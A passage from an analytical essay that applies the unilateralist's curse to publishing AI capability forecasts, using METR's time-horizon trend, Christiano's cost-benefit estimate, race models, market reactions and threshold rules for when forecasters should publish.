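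If V differs between publishers, a high estimate is weaker evidence of error. The forecaster who most favours publishing may be overestimating V, or she may be the best person to publish. Suppose the true value of each forecaster's version varies around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates will be about 2.2 above −1 on average. Half of this excess will be error and half will be real, so the true value of that forecaster's version averages about +0.1. In the original model, the whole excess is error and the value remains −1.

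That calculation favors the publisher. It assumes that forecasters can judge how their version would differ from everyone else's, but most people probably think they are more responsible than average. It also assumes that careful framing lasts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted the original plot. METR's own page explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Who made the plot matters much less once other people are sharing a screenshot of it without the caveats.

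### Shared mistakes and mixed motives

In AI forecasting, errors about V are probably far from independent. The AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, and a Google DeepMind engineer described it as "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly, as Transformer reports. People who entered the subject through the same chart may well have picked up the same views about how such charts affect the world. The probabilities calculated for independent forecasters are therefore probably too high here.

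Forecasters can also share errors in the finding itself. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, which anyone who cited the old figures had repeated. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human timings could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

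These checks suggest that METR's arithmetic is sound, but they use METR's tasks, so they cannot show whether different tasks would give a different trend. AISI's separate tasks are better evidence that growth is fast, at least in cybersecurity. Even so, both organisations mostly use tidy problems with a definite answer. If Naam is right about real work, the apparent agreement between organisations would make the public too confident in a flawed finding. A forecaster who counted each repetition as a confirmation would then overestimate V.

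The assumption that everyone aims only at the common good is also doubtful, since a striking result can bring attention, funding or reputation. Suppose each forecaster adds 0.5 to her estimate of V because of what she stands to gain. If V is −1, the chance that a single forecaster publishes rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five publishes rises from 58% to 84%. The curse does not explain the single forecaster's increase, which would occur even if nobody else had the finding.

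Private motives can also favour silence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress while the company guards the details from competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but that AI companies give it free access to their models. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. None of this is evidence that either organisation acted on such motives, but an outsider cannot infer from publication or silence alone what somebody thought about the common good.

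### Corrections and partial releases

Forecasters can correct a publication but can rarely withdraw it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, publicly revised a set of forecasts only a month after they were made. Such a revision repairs the damage if a forecast was wrong, but not if a finding is correct and harmful, because readers will still know it.

Unlike the genome of a virus, trend findings go out of date. An estimate of what the best models can do in spring is of little use to a rival developer by winter. The harm from publishing too early may therefore last only months, although a race that starts in that time could continue for longer.

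A forecaster who withholds a finding today can still publish it next month, so withholding seems reversible. This is a good argument for waiting when the finding will be just as useful later. The argument is weaker when the finding is a warning that time is short, because people can't recover the months they could have spent preparing.

The model departs furthest from practice in offering only two options. A forecaster can publish a date without the reasoning behind it, a range without the method, or the whole analysis six months late. Partial release is already common:

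- In its redacted report on Anthropic, METR could still share its main conclusions. It had also secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
- Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied 1.97.
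- AISI published its February estimate in May, although it has not said that it delayed on purpose.

Leaving out the method can remove much of the danger, since a competitor learns less from "about twice as fast" than from an explanation of the cause, but it also makes the claim harder to check. McCandlish accepted this drawback when he defended the redactions, and Infobae reports that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. The August report had a different drawback, because "less than two" was defensible as a summary but gave readers the impression of a lower figure than "roughly two" would have.

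Making an analysis safer to publish does not remove the curse, because more people will be willing to release it. Suppose the full analysis has a value of −1 and a vaguer version has a value of −0.5, while forecasters' errors stay the same size. With five forecasters, the chance that at least one publishes is 58% for the full analysis and 84% for the vaguer one. Expected harm therefore falls by only a little more than a quarter, from about 0.58 to 0.42, although the harm from publication is halved.

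Partial releases may also add up. If one forecaster publishes a date, another the method and a third the data, the public has all three, although each forecaster held something back. If several people release the same finding in different levels of detail, the most detailed release determines how much is public. So the curse can apply to how much detail people publish as well as to whether they publish at all.

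### A selected public record

Published findings are not a random sample of all findings, and there is direct evidence of this for AI models. Infobae reports that the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small next to the width of METR's confidence interval, so it deserves little weight, but it fits the expectation that public data lags behind what companies have.

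Forecasters' own decisions may also skew the record, but this is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured which forecasters publish and which hold back. The optimism of those who publish would distort the public picture only if it were correlated with particular findings.

Selective publication could skew the public's picture in either direction. Suppose four forecasters estimate doubling times of 3, 4, 6 and 8 months, which average a little over 5. If the two with the shortest estimates don't publish for fear of encouraging a race, the public sees an average of 7 months. If only those two publish, to raise the alarm, while the others see no reason to bother, the public sees an average of 3.5. Lifland and colleagues hurried out their forecast as a warning, which fits the second pattern, but one case is not enough to tell which pattern is more common.

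### Strong and weak cases

Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where society has not yet built protections, especially with new technologies, poorly regulated areas and rare disasters. In a field like drug development, a researcher can safely pass on a doubtful idea because later stages will test it. AI forecasters mostly publish on websites and forums, where there is often no editor or reviewer to stop a mistake. Given that background, a finding is a strong case for the curse when:

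- several people or organisations have reached it separately, and each can publish without permission;
- they have made real efforts to judge the effects of publishing and still disagree;
- one post would reveal everything sensitive, and a vaguer version would be of little use;
- the information would stay sensitive for years, or could start something that is hard to stop;
- the others are known to have the finding and have had time to publish it.

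It is a weak case when:

- only one group could have made the measurement, as may have been true of METR in March 2025;
- it repeats or recalculates figures that are already public, like most later versions of METR's trend;
- its effect depends mainly on the publisher's credibility or access;
- a company or another party can veto publication, in which case the reversed curse is the more likely problem;
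- the main pressure to publish comes from attention or money, which would distort the decision of a single forecaster too;
- somebody else is clearly about to release it, so that restraint would gain a few weeks at most.

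## What publishing a forecast does, and why estimates differ

The curse can do damage only if V, the value of publishing, is sometimes negative and informed people disagree about when. Otherwise, either every forecast would be worth publishing, or well-meaning people would recognise the harmful ones and withhold them. Whether AI forecasting meets these conditions depends on what happens after somebody publishes a steep trend, which people have argued about far more than they have measured.

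### Routes to harm

The most familiar worry is that publishing a steep trend will attract investment and hurry rival developers, leaving everyone less time to prepare. A developer that learns it has fallen behind may also move staff and chips from safety work to training its next model.

A trend analysis can also point researchers in a productive direction. Scaling laws are probably the best example. They describe how a language model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. McCandlish, who later defended the redactions in METR's report, co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. METR's time-horizon chart helps much less with this, since it shows that models are improving but not how to improve them.

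Finally, a forecast might help make itself come true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI forecasts to Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The chip industry then built its planning around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. AI developers could come to treat a published doubling time as a target in the same way. But Sarma and colleagues do not measure any such effect in AI, and language models drafted most of their report, under human review.

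### Routes to benefit

The same forecast can help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them rethink their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided. A government can't use that trigger unless somebody measures the length of the projects AI systems can complete and tells it the result. The result need not be published, but a private briefing would do little for researchers and voters.

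Forecasts could also lead to better policy, but Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused them, partly because decision-makers cannot tell from a probability alone what difference their own choices would make. A forecaster who counts on a policy response may therefore overestimate V.

Error correction is easier to document. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. About a hundred people had commented on a draft, but after publication a Reddit user objected that the timeline model would predict human-level AI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". In its round-up of reactions, the group admitted that it had built that part of the model in a quick and dirty way, but said it had relied more on a second model,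 which had less of this problem. Publication was useful here, but how useful depends on how many people would otherwise have acted on the mistake.

### Christiano's wild guess

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to weigh the two sides in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped set up ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, and he wanted it to publish more. In August 2023, ARC Evals described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the AI agents it had tested, which were language models set up to carry out tasks in many steps. Christiano was writing about test results, not timelines, but the trade-off is much the same.

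His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

On the benefit side, he argued that developers who underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions. For example, a company decides how much to spend on security by estimating how much harm a stolen model could do. Even a cautious company could fail if it wrongly believed its AI couldn't tell a test from real use. He also expected information about capabilities to shape policy more than investment, at least until a serious accident. He thought realistic gains in understanding could reduce the risk by "tens of percent".

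He accepted that the information could attract investment and give researchers ideas, but he had several reasons for thinking this cost was small:

- The people most eager to build larger models were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little.
- People who work with language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders.
- Progress depends on chips, money, trained staff and customers as well as ideas, so no single influence can account for much of it.
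- Useful tricks tend to turn up anyway. Several people independently discovered that GPT-3 did better when it wrote out its reasoning, all within two months of its release.

Christiano's least obvious reason was that speeding up now may slow things down later. If companies buy more chips this year, they get an immediate boost, but the next one has to wait until somebody builds more chip factories. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day now, through work on agents, would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day would be worth about twice as much, and possibly far more, once AI systems were very powerful, because more people would be working on the risks and would have better systems to study.

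The net effect of one day's acceleration, measured in days at today's value, is then

net effect = (share of the day regained × value of a later day) − 1

| Share of the day regained | A later day is worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

On Christiano's central figures the two effects cancel exactly, which is why he was unsure whether more investment in 2023 was bad, though he leaned towards thinking it mildly harmful. Somebody who thinks that none of the lost day is regained later will see only a loss, however much a later day is worth.

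Christiano's ratio of benefits to costs, between 5 and 10, is based on guesses about both. If he overestimated the benefits by a factor of three and underestimated the costs by a factor of three, the true ratio is between about 0.6 and 1.1, and V could be negative. Errors of that size are easy to make when nobody has measured the benefits or the costs.

They are also large enough to produce the curse. Suppose the costs of publishing some finding are really twice the benefits, and forecasters' estimates of the ratio are typically off by a factor of three. Each forecaster would then wrongly favour publication about 26% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 78% of the time. (This assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of three as one standard deviation.)

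Christiano also appealed to majority opinion among safety researchers, but his case for a high V does not depend on it.

### What has happened since 2023

METR has moved in the direction Christiano wanted and now puts much of its data and code online. Policy-makers and companies have also paid more attention to the risks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other AI companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development.

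Christiano had hoped for such a response, but it is weak evidence for his estimate. People also had three years to watch the systems themselves improve, and they might have reacted the same way without METR's charts. METR's trend became steeper over the same period, which a critic could equally well cite as evidence that openness does harm. Both arguments are weak without some idea of what would have happened if METR had not published its charts.

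One of Christiano's reasons is weaker now, because the half-day he expected to get back depended on agents being neglected. He pointed out that if every kind of AI progress sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, so the average amount regained must be zero. Speeding up neglected areas gives time back because easy work remains for later investors, while speeding up heavily funded areas does the opposite. By 2026 leading companies were selling agents as major products, so by Christiano's reasoning, accelerating agents probably gives back less time than it did in 2023.

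His other arguments have held up better. Information about AI's abilities probably still matters more to outsiders than to developers, and the gap may have grown now that companies keep their strongest models internal for months before release. Nobody seems to have redone his estimate with later evidence.

### When rivals can see each other

Christiano's estimate treats faster AI development as the main harm. Researchers have used a separate group of models to study whether developers take more risks when they know how strong their rivals are.

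In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build a powerful technology. Each team starts with some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left always wins, and the chance that its technology works without disaster equals the amount it gave up.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. B is willing to give up almost all its safety to win. A can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to about 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If B's capability were only 0.1, A could stay ahead with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would fall to 50%. Knowing each other's capability is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close in capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that if the teams are hostile enough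 to each other, the overall danger rises as they learn more.

This result depends on the assumption that the tiniest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager replaced it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a model with two developers, by adding a number for how decisive a lead is. A common formula of this type makes the leader's chance of winning

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

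where m is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 73% if m is 10 and almost always if m is 100.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which developers know nobody's capability, not even their own, with races in which they know only their own or know everyone's. When a lead in capability matters little, no developer cuts corners in any of the three. As leads matter more, the race is at first most dangerous when developers know only their own capability. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when a small lead nearly decides the race.

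Publicity about developers' capabilities has two opposite effects. Developers who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close are tempted to cut corners. But if luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners only slightly improves the chance of winning, which isn't worth the added risk of disaster. Even close rivals then stay fairly careful, so the calming effect on the others outweighs the temptation to cut corners. A developer that knows only its own capability can't tell how close its rivals are, so it may keep taking risks to beat one that is far behind. Rotblat's account of the atomic bomb fits this pattern, since he came to think that he had overestimated the German threat.

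Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology is dangerous too, each developer gets less of the benefit of its own caution and is tempted to leave safety to the other, so the overall risk rises. They warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

In a newer model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, openness helps for another reason. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they slowed to the pace of safety research. Both would do better by slowing down together if racing carried an effective disaster risk above 5% a year.

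Restraint is difficult because one firm might race while the other holds back. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore conclude that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

All these models are about what rivals know about each other, so they apply only indirectly to general forecasts. A company can't learn from a chart of the whole field's progress since 2019 whether it is close to a secret rival. METR's November report on Anthropic fits these models better, because it revealed something to competitors about progress on AI models that Anthropic had not released. A general forecast could still matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model by changing the firms' beliefs about the risk. In the example above, slowing down together would become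 the better option if the forecast led both firms to believe that racing carried an 8% annual chance of disaster rather than 3%.

### Evidence from markets

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether publishing an AI forecast or trend analysis changes investment or the pace of research. The closest evidence is about AI model releases, which also give people new information about how fast AI is improving.

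In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the annual returns buyers can expect, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for releases around which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their median date for general AI earlier. This suggests that investors respond to news about how fast AI is progressing.

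It does not show that investors respond by funding AI. In the simplest economic model, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth in consumption or see less chance of an extreme outcome such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss models in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth, and they cannot tell which explanation is right. A new AI model is also a product people can use, so its release may affect markets in ways a chart would not.

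Share prices come closer to showing the feared effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares of companies with more exposure to AI did better than those of companies with less in the days around 29 model releases. A company gets no money when investors trade its shares among themselves, but a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later.

News about one developer can also hurt its competitors. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu AI lost 35.1% of its market value after the release of Kimi K3, a rival model. The market reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once, but it reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 only after the first analyses and adoption figures had appeared. The delay could mean that published analysis affects share prices when the release itself does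 not. But the paper warns against reading its figures as causal, because much other news came out on the same days.

A published scenario may have affected share prices in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published a fictional memo dated June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the memo described a world in which AI had displaced so many office workers that US unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 38%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo might have partly caused that week's fall in the market. According to Oninvest, bank shares had their worst day since April 2025, and software companies' shares fell by more than 4%.

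Citrini's founder, van Geelen, said the reaction surprised him and that he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had expected it, so he had misjudged an important effect of publishing it. He also thought investors were already anxious and the essay had only triggered a reaction. If so, the essay itself accounts for only part of the fall in prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices in the same period but left 23 February, the first trading day after publication, out of its main results because it overlapped with another event a day later. Even if the essay did cause part of the fall, the companies whose shares fell were mostly ones that AI might replace, which doesn't show whether a steep trend would bring more money to AI developers.

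### *AI 2027* and the talk of short timelines

Critics of *AI 2027* have said it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, took the criticism seriously when the journalist Jasmine Sun raised it in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview from the months after publication. He worried that AI companies would put the scenario in investor presentations and use its story of a race with China to justify cutting corners on safety.

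Kokotajlo defended *AI 2027* by saying that it made little difference to the companies' fundraising or behaviour, because they would find some other excuse if it didn't exist. He also thought that the public needed to know where AI was heading, and that this benefit was well worth the risk. He and his co-authors had already said in a footnote to the scenario that they were not trying to bring it about and hoped it would not happen, but a forecast can encourage a race whatever its authors want.

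Sun also asked whether AI models might learn to seize power from such stories in their training data. Kokotajlo replied that nobody should trust a system whose good behaviour depended on not having read *AI 2027*. This is a fair point about building safe AI, but it does not show that training badly built systems on these stories is harmless.

The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and its staff gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the US could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Critics took this as proof that the scenario had left readers thinking about the race. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president was discussing a pause. Vance's answer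 is consistent with both the harm Kokotajlo feared and the benefit he hoped for, and nobody knows what Vance would have said without reading the scenario.

The claim about earlier talk of short timelines is even harder to check. In a 2021 online discussion among people worried about AI risk, one participant said that such talk had some effect on scaling-law research, which had some effect on OpenAI's decision to build much larger models. The participant still thought that public discussion had probably done more good than harm. The participant offered no documents or dates for either effect, and because each was only "some effect", the original talk could have had very little influence on OpenAI's decision.

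Another participant in the same discussion argued that saying timelines are short gives developers little they can use, but explaining which neglected line of research makes them short could lead people to work on it. If the claim about OpenAI is true, the harm probably came mostly from the explanation.

On the other side, the corresponding author on a paper about AI progress wrote in a forum comment that the fear of attracting investment had not come true. The author had noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, when the paper came out. This is a very weak test, because if Nvidia is worth $3 trillion, an extra $10 billion of value would raise its share price by only 0.3%, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary day's movements. The author also said that venture capitalists who took short timelines seriously seemed to invest in small companies building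 on existing models, because most of their funds were too small to invest in the leading developers. The author admitted that the people who got in touch were probably not typical.

### Why informed people still disagree

Much of the disagreement about V is about whose behaviour a forecast changes. Christiano and Kokotajlo both think that developers already know most of what a forecast would contain, or would do the same things without it, so the main effect is on outsiders. The participant who blamed talk of short timelines for speeding up OpenAI thinks that many important people in AI read these discussions and sometimes act on them. Each view could be right about some findings, because a developer has probably already noticed a general trend but may learn something new from a neglected method or a rival's internal results.

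People also disagree about how much a small lead is worth. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development so quickly that a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. If so, the race is highly decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found public knowledge of capabilities most dangerous in such races. Someone who expects progress to be slower and to depend more on luck should worry less about revealing who is ahead. Forecasters who accept the same trend data can therefore reach different conclusions about whether V is positive.

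Experience does little to settle these disputes, because forecasters almost never find out what their publications caused. Van Geelen got unusually quick feedback from the stock market, but even that was ambiguous. Without clear feedback, people with poor judgement about V have little chance to improve, so estimates of V are likely to stay far apart.

The public debate may also make publishing look better than it is. Christiano was defending a group he had helped to create, Kokotajlo was defending his own scenario, and the author who watched Nvidia's share price was defending their own paper. People who think discussing timelines is dangerous have a reason not to explain in public exactly how the danger works. Christiano noted in 2023 that hardly anyone had set out the case against sharing in detail, and he counted this in favour of sharing. This is weaker support if the people with the best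 arguments against publishing are also the least willing to publish them.

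## Raising one's own threshold and deferring to others

Forecasters can change how they act on their estimates of V, even if those estimates never get much better. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each forecaster should become less likely to publish alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. Under the same principle, where any member can veto publication, each should veto less readily.

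The principle sets a target but not a method for reaching it. The group would also breach the principle by publishing too little, as it would if all ten forecasters kept every sensitive finding private.

A forecaster can comply by talking to the others first, but that takes time and may reveal the finding. She can also comply without talking to anyone, either by revising her estimate of V because others seem to judge differently (epistemic deference) or by keeping her estimate and following a rule about what to do (moral deference).

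### Supposing that everyone else has held back

Experienced bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than their own guess, which economists call bid shading. The bidder who guessed $130 for the jar of coins works out what it would probably hold if she won, which is well below $130, and lowers her bid.

A forecaster can do the same by estimating V as if everyone else who holds the finding has withheld it. This supposition may be false, but that does no harm because her decision makes little difference if somebody else publishes. Her decision matters only if all the others hold back, so she needs to get that case right, and the others' estimates would then probably be lower than hers.

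*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that this reasoning becomes circular if followed carelessly. A forecaster with a good impression of publishing thinks that if nobody else publishes, they must all have a bad impression, so she should keep quiet. But the others can reason the same way, in which case they would all keep quiet whatever their impressions were. She would then learn nothing from their silence and might as well trust her own impression. If everyone does that, though, silence is again evidence of a bad impression.

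Forecasters can avoid the curse if they are all somewhat cautious. In the post's model, each forecaster has only a good or a bad impression, so being somewhat cautious means choosing at random. With fifteen forecasters whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each one with a good impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. Few people would make such a decision at random. If forecasters have numerical estimates, they can instead all publish only when their estimate exceeds a threshold above zero.

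### How high the threshold should be

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a simple case. The true values of sensitive findings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half of all findings are worth publishing. Each forecaster's error follows the same curve, independently of the others. They all publish if their estimate is above a shared threshold, T. As the 2013 version of the paper sets out, the best T is the one that maximises the average, over all possible values of V, of

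V × (1 − F(T − V)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one of the N forecasters publishes. Raising T slightly changes the outcome only when one forecaster's estimate is right at the threshold and all the others are below it. If V is negative on average in such cases, the group gains by raising T. If V is positive on average, the group loses. At the best threshold the average is therefore zero:

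expected V, given that her estimate is T and all the others are below T = 0

For two forecasters this takes four steps.

1. Her estimate is T. Before she made it, her best guess of V was 0. Both are equally reliable, so her best guess is now halfway between them, at T/2. The variance of her remaining uncertainty about V is 1/2.
2. She therefore expects her colleague's estimate to be around T/2 as well. Its variance is 3/2 (1/2 for her uncertainty about V and 1 for the colleague's error), so its standard deviation is about 1.22.
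3. She supposes that the colleague held back, so the colleague's estimate is below T. That cuts off the top of the bell curve at a point a = 0.41 × T standard deviations above its centre. The average of what remains is φ(a)/Φ(a) standard deviations below the centre, where φ is the height of the curve at a and Φ is the share of the curve below a.
4. Each point by which the colleague's estimate falls short of what she expected lowers her best guess of V by a third of a point, because her uncertainty about V makes up a third of the variance in step 2.

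Putting these together gives

expected V = T/2 − 0.41 × φ(a)/Φ(a)

With a threshold of zero, the expected value is −0.33. A forecaster whose estimate is just above zero should therefore expect publication to do harm whenever her decision matters. With a threshold of 1, it is +0.27, so the pair would withhold findings they should release. The two terms cancel at T = 0.54, where both are 0.27.

The same condition applies to larger groups, but solving it requires a computer. The table gives the thresholds and their effects. Bostrom and colleagues state the thresholds for groups of two and four, and the rest are new calculations.

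| Forecasters | Best threshold | Harmful finding (V = −1) comes out, threshold 0 | Same, best threshold | Good finding (V = +1) stays private, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82% | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 97% | 4% | 1% |

The improvement is large, and the forecasters don't need to communicate to achieve it. Ten forecasters who use the right threshold make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one forecaster alone, because each publishes a finding only with unusually strong grounds for thinking it beneficial.

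The remedy works much less well when that last condition fails, as it does in the version with only good and bad impressions, where nobody can have unusually strong grounds. By the formulas in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, fifteen forecasters who are each right 75% of the time, and who randomise in the best way, still publish a harmful finding 43% of the time and withhold a good one 18% of the time. Adding more forecasters barely changes these figures. The 43% is still far better than the 99% chance of publishing a harmful finding if they all trust their impressions, but a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Many forecasters probably have little more than a vague impression of what a publication would do, so the table above may overstate how well the remedy works.

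Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that if identical forecasters want the same thing, cannot communicate and already use the best shared threshold, none of them can improve the expected outcome by changing her threshold alone. If one of them could, so could each of the others. They could then all shift their thresholds slightly and improve the expected outcome together, which is impossible if the shared threshold was already the best.

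### When she has to guess how many others have the finding

The tenth forecaster in the opening example had an estimate of +2, and the group's estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.25. If the true values of such findings vary by about the same amount, every threshold in the table must be multiplied by 2.25. The threshold for ten forecasters becomes 3.4, so she should have kept her chart private. With three forecasters, the threshold would be about 1.8 and she should publish, but with four, it would be 2.25 and she should not.

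She may not know how many people have the finding. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she alone has it and a 50% chance that nine others have it too. If the others are equally unsure and use the same rule, the right threshold is 0.13 in the table's units. Using the average group size of 5.5 would give a threshold of about 1.2, which is much too high.

If she is alone, her decision always matters. If nine others have the finding and their thresholds are as low as hers, it matters only about 6% of the time, because one of them will almost certainly publish anyway. V averages around −1 in that 6% of cases, so they count slightly against publishing. The threshold rises to about 1.0 if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that she is alone, and to 1.51 if she is certain that nine others have the finding.

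A modest chance of being alone is therefore a strong argument for publishing, but it is also convenient for a researcher who already wants to publish to believe she has that chance. People who make a discovery tend not to hear about others who made it and kept quiet. The researcher should have some reason to think she is alone, such as access to unreleased models or a measurement that would take a rival months to make.

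She also has to avoid counting the others' silence twice, because the threshold already assumes that they held back. If she later learns that nine colleagues have had the finding for a year, she should use the threshold for ten people, but she should not also lower her estimate because of their silence.

### What other people's estimates can teach her

The threshold relies on an imagined disagreement, but a forecaster can learn more from knowing what someone else thinks about publishing. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different information. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

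Suppose two forecasters both start out thinking that publishing a finding is equally likely to do good or harm. One then studies how investors react to charts and puts the chance of good at 80%. The other studies how governments react and puts it at 30%. They share their estimates but not their reasons. If both know that their evidence is independent, the first can work out that her colleague's evidence shifted the odds of good from even to 3 to 7. She multiplies her own odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7 and gets 12 to 7, or 63%. Her colleague does the equivalent calculation and gets the same result. Neither can reasonably keep the original estimate, because each now has a summary of the other's evidence.

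If everybody's estimates of V agreed in this way, no single optimist would decide for the group. But this result depends on a shared prior. If the second forecaster was at 30% before looking at any evidence, because he has always believed that publicity intensifies races, the first can learn nothing from his number except that a sensible person believes this. Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts seems to come from such differences in priors. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors "problematic", although *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the case for extra caution holds without it, as long as a forecaster thinks the others' judgements carry some information.

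Common knowledge is also hard to get. A forecaster who asks colleagues how they would feel about publishing a steeper trend reveals a good deal by asking. Some reasons are hard to share because they consist of confidential data or a feel for how a company's managers think, so a forecaster who has them can't know how much weight others would give them.

### Obeying a rule without changing one's mind

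Moral deference avoids these problems because it doesn't require the forecaster to change her beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". She can still believe the others are wrong about her chart, but she publishes it only if the rule allows it.

Their simplest rule is that the tallest person able to publish decides, and everyone else does nothing. The rule works because it picks one person regardless of their estimate, so the decision no longer goes to whoever has the highest estimate. With V at −1, the chance of publication is 16% however many people have the finding. But the rule gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, it requires people to know who else has the finding, and nobody would accept it. A more natural rule of the same type would leave the decision to whoever made the finding first.

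Bostrom and colleagues compared several rules for five forecasters by plotting the payoff at each true value of V. Acting on the pooled estimates and holding a real majority vote both come close to what a group with perfect knowledge of V would achieve. Raising the threshold does somewhat less well, followed by the tallest-decides rule, but both greatly reduce the losses of forecasters who act on their own estimates. The table gives a single figure for each rule. These figures are new and use the same assumptions as the threshold calculation.

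| Rule for five forecasters | Publishes if V = −1 | Publishes if V = +1 | Average payoff, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% | 91% |
| Real majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
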